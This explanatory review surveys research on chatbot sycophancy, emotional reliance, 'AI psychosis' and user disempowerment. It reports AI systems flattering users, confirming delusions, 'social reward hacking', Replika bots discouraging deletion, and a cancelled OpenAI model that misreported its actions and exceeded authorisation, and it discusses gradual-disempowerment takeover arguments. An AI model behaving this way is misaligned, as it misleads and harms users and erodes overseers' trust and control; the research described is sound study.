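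A few experts had a bad feeling about the model, although its test results were good. OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have revealed the model's sycophancy, since flattery raises users' ratings and OpenAI had used those ratings both to train the model and to judge it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

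According to OpenAI's description of its safety checks, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do, along with a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. It had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. This is a small confirmation that counts of published papers miss some research inside companies, and that such research may have little influence on the product.

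OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the user trials looked good. It admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus and said the subject would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. The earlier account had also promised to let users choose between personalities, which would help people who dislike flattery but not those who enjoy it.

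The episode somewhat supports the idea that companies will fix bad products without outside help. OpenAI acted within days, accepted some damage to its reputation, and described its mistakes in unusual detail. But it was reacting to flattery so crude that people complained. A milder version that raised ratings without embarrassing anyone would have passed the same checks.

### What flattery does to people

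Computer scientists and psychologists at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon ran the first large experiments on the people being flattered. They published the results in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al.). They argued that earlier tests had defined sycophancy too narrowly, as agreement with a stated claim. Suppose someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you." A test of agreement would count this answer as independent because the chatbot disagreed with the user, even though it told them what they wanted to hear.

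They therefore measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. According to the paper, the models did so "49% more often than humans", and press accounts have disagreed about whether this means 49% or 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. An increase of 49% would put the models at 58%, and an increase of 49 points would put them at 88%. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the figures for each model, which range from 77% to 94% and average 87%. The gap is therefore in percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. (The 49 is presumably an average over three sets of questions, where the figures were 48, 51 and 47.)

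These percentages leave out the majority of replies, which neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. If every reply is counted, two of the 11 models endorsed the action about as often as people did or less often, while the other nine still endorsed it more often. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of a set of online forum disputes where the forum's readers had decided the user was in the wrong.

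Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person got either a flattering reply, which took their side, or a critical one, which said they were wrong. The table compares the two groups.

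| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

"Making amends" covers apologising, trying to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Labelling the reply as AI-generated made people trust it less, but did not make it less persuasive.

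People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that relies on such figures has a reason to keep the flattery, and Cheng and colleagues doubted that the market would solve the problem. They suggested that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

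The main weakness was the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which is harsher than most advisers would be. In the live chats, average belief in being right was about 5.2 on a seven-point scale after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. If people who had talked to nobody would have given themselves 4.7, then flattery caused only half of the difference. The team tried neutral replies, but found people often took them as approval. The live chats also concerned disputes in which either side could reasonably be right, so participants who felt more certain were not obviously mistaken. The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether the apologies were ever made or what happens after a year of such conversations.

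OpenAI had removed an extreme case of flattery, but the model-by-model figures suggest that a less noticeable tendency to take the user's side remained. The tested version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, predated the withdrawn update and endorsed users in 91% of its clear answers to requests for advice. GPT-5, released a few months after the episode, also scored 91%. On statements describing harmful behaviour, GPT-5 endorsed 57% compared with GPT-4o's 67%, but it took a clear position on so few of them that this comparison is shaky. Claude and Gemini endorsed fewer than 30% of the same statements, which suggests that a developer's choices make a considerable difference.

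### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that could complete difficult tasks from start to finish without help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

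Both faults affect users. For example, someone could lose their files if an AI agent falsely reports that it has backed them up. But the reports do not mention flattery, dependence or damage to anyone's judgement. Safety researchers had worried about faults of this kind for a decade, because an AI that misreports its actions and exceeds its authority is hard to control.

Comparing the two decisions is a little unfair, because OpenAI changed its procedures in between. In April 2025 it used tests for deception mostly to track progress, and after the GPT-4o episode it promised to let such problems block a release. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, OpenAI required an alignment test before its own staff could use a model. The embarrassment over flattery may have helped to create the rules that stopped a deceptive model, although this connection does not appear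 in the reports.

Jain also described a trade-off, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026). A model should stay within what the user has authorised, but not be so lazy that it gives up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, which customers would presumably have liked. OpenAI cancelled the release anyway, so it is evidently willing to hold back a more capable product over some kinds of misbehaviour.

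### Harm to users, or a stand-in for something worse?

Sycophancy seems to have entered alignment research as a stand-in for other safety problems. Cotra used it to explain how people could lose control of AI, Perez's team tested for it alongside a preference for avoiding shutdown, and Sharma's team used it to draw conclusions about supervision. This fits the view that safety researchers avoided users' problems because the stakes looked too low, and took one up once someone had linked it to catastrophe. A lack of products explains the timing less well, because Perez's team worked before chatbots had a mass audience, using their employer's models. It also helped that sycophancy was easy to measure, since a computer can check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer.

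Most developments from 2025 onwards concerned harm to users. OpenAI changed its release rules after complaints about a product, and the experiments in *Science* were about relationships between people. This work is connected to the earlier alignment research, because Cheng's team started from the definition in Sharma's paper and broadened it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy also uses Cotra's phrase in its argument for protecting consumers, defining a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The brief followed a newspaper report about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them spiralling.

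Users therefore benefited from research that was mostly about something else, but that focus may also have delayed research on users themselves. While researchers treated sycophancy as an example of failed oversight, it was natural to test whether a model endorsed a falsehood. *Science* published experiments on whether flattered people apologise five years after Cotra's post.

Even now, the effect on users has probably not become core research. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research still focused on misled raters rather than misled users. At OpenAI, sycophancy is now supposed to be grounds for stopping a release. The difficult case would be a model that is honest about its actions, stays within its instructions and does well in user trials, but flatters people slightly more than the last one. OpenAI has promised to take that seriously, but it has not publicly held back a model for that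 reason.

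## Emotional reliance on chatbots: who studied it first

Cheng and colleagues measured how a flattering chatbot affects people in one sitting. Emotional reliance, in which someone depends on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms the rest of their life, takes longer to develop. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers had studied attachment to machines for decades before alignment researchers began to, mostly from 2024 onwards.

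### From ELIZA to Replika

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells this story to show that people can get attached to a machine that is not at all clever. It also describes experiments from the 1990s in which people preferred computers that praised them and resembled them in personality. Psychologists therefore had evidence about flattering machines nearly twenty years before the first alignment agendas.

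Most of those experiments lasted a single session. Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, let researchers study longer relationships. The studies that Kirk and colleagues cite came from psychology, human-computer interaction and law rather than from alignment. They found that some users depended on Replika in ways that resembled an unhealthy relationship with a person, while others were less lonely or felt supported in a way that could help prevent suicide. Loneliness often came before the attachment, so Replika's most attached users might be lonelier than other people even if the app did them no harm.

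People could download Replika from 2017. Its early versions were crude, but ELIZA had been crude too, so a lack of products is a poor explanation for the absence of alignment researchers from early work on emotional reliance.

### Two episodes in early 2023

In January 2023 a LessWrong user called blaked published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, which described falling in love with "Charlotte", a character on Character.AI, a website where people talk to invented characters. Blaked had followed AI safety for years and knew how such programs worked. Blaked was most frightened that a more capable AI might have talked its way out of human control.

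Many commenters also saw the story as an early sign of something worse. One thought manipulating people into wild actions would be much easier for an AI than inventing nanotechnology. Another advised safety researchers to stop using AI for fun, because they were the kind of people who would get addicted. A reader who had developed romantic feelings for several Character.AI bots wrote that it was "clearly not good for me mentally" and that they were trying to stop. The forum had first-hand accounts of emotional reliance soon after ChatGPT came out, but these did not lead to a research programme.

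The next month, Replika's makers removed the app's erotic and romantic features, and users reported heartbreak. Kirk and colleagues connect this to the older worry about AI systems that resist shutdown. Replika chatbots had sometimes tried to talk users out of deleting the app, but even a chatbot that doesn't do this is hard to switch off if thousands of people would grieve for it.

### When the relationship changes what the user wants

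Kirk worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Gabriel, who led the 2024 study of AI assistants, was at Google DeepMind. In their paper, they treat relationships with chatbots as an alignment problem.

Intent alignment already had trouble with assistants that change what their users want. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship makes this problem harder, because the user's opinion of the chatbot can change along with their wishes, so their feedback becomes a less reliable check.

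Suppose someone moves to a new city in the autumn and asks a chatbot for help making friends. They talk every evening, and the chatbot is patient and always available. By spring, the user no longer wants to meet anybody. The chatbot did what the user wanted each evening, and the user would give it an excellent rating, but it failed to help them make friends, which is what they wanted in the autumn.

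Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the company or the user intending it.

"Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" proposes judging a system by its influence on the user's psychology and relationships over time. A developer would have to decide whether the chatbot should serve the user's present wishes or challenge them for the sake of later ones. If the chatbot helped to form a preference, the developer would need a way to tell whether that preference was still the user's own. The developer would also have to weigh the comfort the chatbot offers against the human company it might replace.

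Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant could sometimes make its help slightly harder to get, so that users keep their skills, or show users patterns in the relationship that they might not approve of on reflection. They also want safety researchers to study real people in natural settings, whereas Carroll's and Williams's teams had relied on simulated users.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. The user in the new city, for example, may have been manipulated or may have discovered that they like being alone. This is the proposal's weakest point, and also where a developer would most need guidance. Carroll's method for recommenders had the same difficulty with someone who learns to love jazz.

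### What OpenAI and MIT measured

A few weeks later, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the largest studies of the subject up to then. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, adopted Kirk's term and cited Williams's experiment as evidence of social reward hacking. Alignment research therefore influenced how they framed the question, but their measures of loneliness and dependence came from psychology.

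In the first study, an AI model checked more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for up to 25 signs of emotion or attachment, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No human read the conversations. Phang and colleagues focused on people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, because they expected speech to encourage attachment. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

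Even among about 6,000 power users, most people hardly ever showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of these users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey, 1,743 of them from power users. Only a minority of power users and of other respondents thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Over three months, most power users' behaviour changed little, while a few became more emotional and a few less so. The team could not tell why from the records, since someone who starts to confide in a chatbot may, for example, have just lost their job.

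*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, a randomised trial, in detail. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, practical topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

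| Measure | Scale | Average at first measurement | People who used ChatGPT more each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | Lonelier |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | 3.23 | Less contact |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | More dependent |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | More problematic |

(The first measurement of dependence and problematic use was after one week, and the other two were at the start.)

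On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also had slightly less contact with other people. The heaviest users lost more contact and became more dependent. This relationship was real but weak. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the differences between people in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047). Usage was also low, averaging about five minutes a day with a maximum of 28, so the trial did not include lonely people who talk to an assistant for hours every night.

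The voice results contradicted many people's expectations. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. These advantages shrank as use increased, and at high use the professional voice was linked to less social contact and more problematic use than text.

Having personal conversations made people slightly lonelier, but also less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, practical conversations were linked to more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and lost confidence in their own. If so, a company that looked only for affectionate messages would miss them.

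### What the trial could not show

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. The results for heavy users therefore do not show that ChatGPT harmed them, because people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but this adjustment would not account for someone who became lonelier during the study because a relationship ended in the second week.

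The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness could have come from the time of year. The researchers mention holidays as a possible cause. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the study, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Phang and colleagues add that 28 days may be too short, and that people assigned a topic and a voice may not get as attached as people who choose them.

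### Why outsiders needed the company

Emotionally attached users are rare, which makes them hard to find. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. If a psychologist surveyed 1,000 random users, the sample would contain one or two of them on average, with a 22% chance of containing none (0.9985^1000). OpenAI could look up its heaviest users each day and compare what people said about themselves with what they did.

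The trial also depended on OpenAI, which set up accounts where ChatGPT had altered personalities. MIT in turn did work that OpenAI could not properly do alone, because the researchers thought people should consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, and because ChatGPT's records lacked much of the personal information they needed.

This supports the idea that companies' control of data held research back. That control does not fully explain the delay, because researchers without company data could still have run a smaller trial comparing people who used a public chatbot with people who used none. They could also have recruited people from support groups or companion forums, if they did not need to know how typical those people were.

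### Users who thought they had woken an AI

In 2025, some of these users came to alignment researchers. JustisMills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) partly for people whose posts LessWrong had rejected because a chatbot had helped write them. Some believed their chatbot had become conscious and chosen a name, often "Nova". Others thought they and the chatbot had discovered a new approach to AI alignment.

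JustisMills blamed the way companies train chatbots on people's ratings. Most people do not want a mystical awakening, but when a user's leading questions show that they do, the chatbot's answers go along with it. A chatbot would praise a worthless theory as warmly as a good one. A commenter from a company studying AI consciousness objected that nobody knows whether these systems have experiences. JustisMills agreed that the question was open, but thought a special conversation with a random user was very unlikely to make a chatbot conscious.

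Other posts followed, and people began to speak of "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. LessWrong's topic page, *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025), warned that the cases were anecdotal and that chatbots might only be speeding up delusions people already had. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* also asked whether chatbots were making people ill or attracting people who were already ill.

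The most popular post was Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, from September 2025, with 707 points, more than four times as many as the most popular post tagged with sycophancy. Lopez described chatbot personas that talked about spirals and awakening and got users to post texts online that could bring out the same persona in other chatbots. Lopez called a persona parasitic if it spread this way and harmed its user, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs. Cases rose sharply at the start of April 2025, a few weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In the comments, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

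In the discussion of *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one reader argued that if users believed they were helping conscious beings in distress, this was misguided altruism rather than parasitism. (Fang and colleagues mention a similar pattern in research on Replika, where dependent users often felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs.) Lopez replied that the users' motives did not make the personas less harmful, and that the chatbots had also given people an inflated sense of their own importance. Another reader thought the users were in charge and the AI only amplified their ideas. A third wanted more people to campaign for AI rights, and feared that calling these systems parasites would make alignment harder.

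One commenter described their own episode, which had lasted from April to June. Another replied that it sounded like textbook mania and advised them to see a psychologist. Lopez also wished that a psychiatrist would comment. Forum members had found the cases quickly but lacked the expertise to assess them.

Tim Hua tried a more systematic approach in *AI Induced Psychosis*, using one AI model to play users with delusions and testing how other models responded. Hua judged the replies partly by guidelines for human therapists. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in a comment reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*. He doubted that current models were clever enough to be therapists, and he disliked the idea of an AI using gentle questions to move people away from their beliefs without confronting them. This is standard practice for therapists, but it might look like manipulation when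 it comes from a machine that talks to millions of people.

Writing about these harms remained closely linked to concerns about catastrophe. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about human extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, documents how cases of psychosis continued despite companies' efforts to prevent them. But JustisMills's post, which had no takeover scenario, received 315 points, so by then readers were also interested in the users.

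Better evidence arrived in 2026, when Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. LessWrong's *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2026) calls this probably the best academic account. Most of the participants came from a support group, so the study cannot show how common such harm is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Moore and colleagues want developers to test for delusional spirals and lawmakers to treat alignment as a public health issue.

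*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) compared how models respond to delusions after long and short conversations. Some models became less safe as the conversation went on. The safer ones often used the relationship to help the person, for example by admitting their own earlier mistakes. A short test can therefore overstate one model's safety and understate another's. The paper calls the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure", because some models resisted it.

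### What the lawsuits allege

In 2024 the family of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, where he had talked extensively to a fictional character. In response, *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, revisited blaked's story, which the host had often thought about since January 2023.

Cases against OpenAI have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Cole's *Tell Everyone* (2026) describes the case of a 40-year-old man who allegedly became emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

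These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm chatbots cause. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. But a court can order a company to hand over records that researchers would otherwise never see.

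### From a research topic to a release test

OpenAI's safety researchers knew about emotional reliance before the lawsuits against the company. Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) reports that the system card for GPT-4o, the safety document published with the model, had a section on emotional reliance. Some early testers had used language that suggested they were forming a connection with the model.

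More than a year later, on 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for future models. Its *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* confirms that the test became part of the safety review before release.

OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* lists the test under "disallowed content", and an AI model checks whether replies break the policy on unhealthy dependence. The test therefore appears to be the responsibility of the staff who write and enforce the company's content rules, with advice from outside clinicians, rather than of those who study deception or loss of control.

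OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. The company warned that its estimates could change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standard for an acceptable reply. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across all of OpenAI's mental health topics. The scores also cover only the model's replies, so someone could receive 100 acceptable replies a day, each recommending human company, and still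 see nobody.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduced voice models in July 2026 that can listen while they speak and follow a person's pauses and interruptions. They became the default for free and paying users. In the MIT trial, people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so a more natural voice might increase use further. The 0.15% estimate predates these models.

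### Benefits, and the cost of protecting people

Some people are better off with a chatbot. Some Replika users felt less lonely, and participants in the MIT trial who were already quite dependent after a week became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Measures that make every chatbot colder could therefore hurt some of the people they are meant to protect.

Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to see other people. Their own results are a reason for caution, because heavy users of the professional voice did worse on some measures. A lonely person may also experience the chatbot's growing distance as another rejection.

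Restrictions can also override user autonomy. Replika's users had chosen a romantic companion, and the company changed it without their agreement. One of Lopez's commenters argued more generally that these users are adults, and that escaping into conversations with AI is not the unhealthiest way to cope with a hard life. Lopez also saw nothing wrong with being friends with an AI, and objected only where there was harm.

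Companies will also restrict the wrong people. Suppose that 1,500 in a million users are unhealthily attached, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. If the company limits the conversations of everyone flagged, almost nine in ten of the people it restricts will not be unhealthily attached.

The argument from choice is weaker if the chatbot helped produce the choice, as it may have for the user in the new city. Companies could respect both concerns by giving people information and letting them set their own limits. They could, for instance, adopt Vendrov and Nixon's idea of a monthly summary of how users had spent their time. Some users would read it and cancel their subscription, which may make companies hesitate to offer one.

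## User disempowerment: how autonomy entered alignment research

People can let a chatbot decide things for them without feeling any affection for it. Someone might ask it whether to take a job, how to answer a sister's angry message and what to think about a local election, and follow its suggestion every time. User disempowerment occurs when an interaction with an AI assistant leaves a person's beliefs, values or actions less their own. In January 2026 Anthropic published a study that looked for it in 1.5 million conversations. The research grew out of an older worry that humanity would gradually lose control of its future. Individual users were at first a small part of that worry.

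### Early warnings about human judgement

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine surprising its makers. In one of his examples, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can have a machine try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

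Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and people's reasoning would slowly lose its influence over society's direction. He called this "going out with a whimper". The restaurant case has the same structure, but Bob matters to Christiano's argument mainly because people like him steer society. If Bob lost his savings but kept voting sensibly, his loss would not make the outcome Christiano described more likely.

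Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, used "enfeeblement" to mean people becoming physically or mentally weaker because AI helps them or interferes with them. They called this a serious risk to the value of human society, but they included it in the report because weaker people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technology and make extinction more likely. They suggested tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to detect a widespread decline. To keep the report focused, they left out problems that did not threaten humanity's existence, and said they were not judging the importance of those problems.

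Later that year, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that helps its owners change people's minds. He expected slow progress, improving defences and a modest decline in how well people reason together, rather than a world driven insane. Even that decline worried him, because a society that is worse at noticing problems would also be worse at noticing that its AI is unsafe. The post's subtitle presented this as a kind of AI takeover, a framing Kokotajlo later called a mistake.

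By 2020, safety researchers therefore had arguments for studying how AI affects people's minds, and Critch and Krueger had even listed things to measure. But each argument was based on what would happen to humanity afterwards.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned such worries into a full argument. Krueger, who had also worked on recommenders that change their users, was one of the six researchers. They reason as follows:

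1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to look after them.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
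4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying, and the new laws may make it richer still.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

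In this scenario, each company, ministry and household replaces people with AI that is better or cheaper, and those who refuse fall behind. This could happen even if nobody builds an AI that schemes or seeks power, and even if every AI does what its operator wants, so solving intent alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues write about users partly in their discussion of culture, which covers AI companions. The person who moved to a new city and stopped wanting to meet anybody would be one of millions who got their company, and perhaps their opinions, from machines. The group also proposed ways to measure how far AI was displacing people, and presented the argument to mainstream machine-learning researchers in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

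### Is it a separate danger?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a partly sympathetic reader, argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone. The notes rate scenarios in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

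The economic objection in the notes is that people who no longer earn wages could still own shares, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only useful while a state enforces it. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses a pension may be unable to earn more, and may go hungry.

Another question in the notes is how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose power if truthful AI advisers were there to warn them. Defenders of the idea point to the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. An AI that faithfully served an institution might likewise leave its leader with little to do beyond signing off on decisions. Another reader objected that English kings lost their power through war and revolution, which sounds more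 like an ordinary takeover.

The disagreement about culture matters most for user autonomy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people with money will still decide what to consume. It expects those who choose well to visibly flourish and others to copy them. This is a good argument if people's tastes are their own. The reply is that culture shapes those tastes. If so, being able to choose does little to protect people's autonomy. Carroll's simulated users, for example, came to want what the recommender gave them.

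The notes also suggest leaving most of the work until later, since people would have time to understand a gradual problem and better AI to help them. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2016. The argument is less persuasive for this problem than for most gradual ones, because this problem could damage the judgement people would need to notice it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold. If failing institutions could no longer supply chips, electricity or trained engineers, AI might stop improving before people had lost control.

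### Defining disempowerment in a single conversation

A year after *Gradual Disempowerment*, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to individual chats. Mrinank Sharma led the work, as he had led the 2023 study of sycophancy. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, supervised it.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A chatbot could do all of this to the would-be restaurateur:

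- **Beliefs.** It convinces them that a weak business plan is sound.
- **Value judgements.** They care most about evenings with their children, but come away thinking that ambition should come first.
- **Actions.** They ask it for a resignation letter and send it unchanged, although it is much ruder to their employer than they would have been.

The definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when someone who uses GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. A lost skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Losing the ability to tell good advice from bad would presumably count.

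Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for four conditions that might make such distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

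AI models read the conversations so that researchers did not have to look at anyone's private chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed chats where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as technical requests, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

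Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating passes even if the human rating was "mild" or "severe". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

### How common it was

The 1.5 million conversations came from Claude's consumer service in one week of December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

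| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The rate was 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues apply this rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 severe conversations a day, or about 28 million a year. This assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users. It also counts conversations rather than people, so someone whose delusion the chatbot confirmed every evening would add 365 to the yearly total.

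The risk was highest in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment (9.5% in Anthropic's summary), as did 5–6% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

In some of the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". It also labelled users' partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote romantic messages with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and scripts, and seldom argued. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with something the user already thought, and rarely by inventing things outright. But a chatbot can write someone's romantic messages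 without flattering them, and Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because people were also giving up their judgement voluntarily.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the risk of disempowerment generally rose with each of the four conditions.

### Ratings, and the rise during 2025

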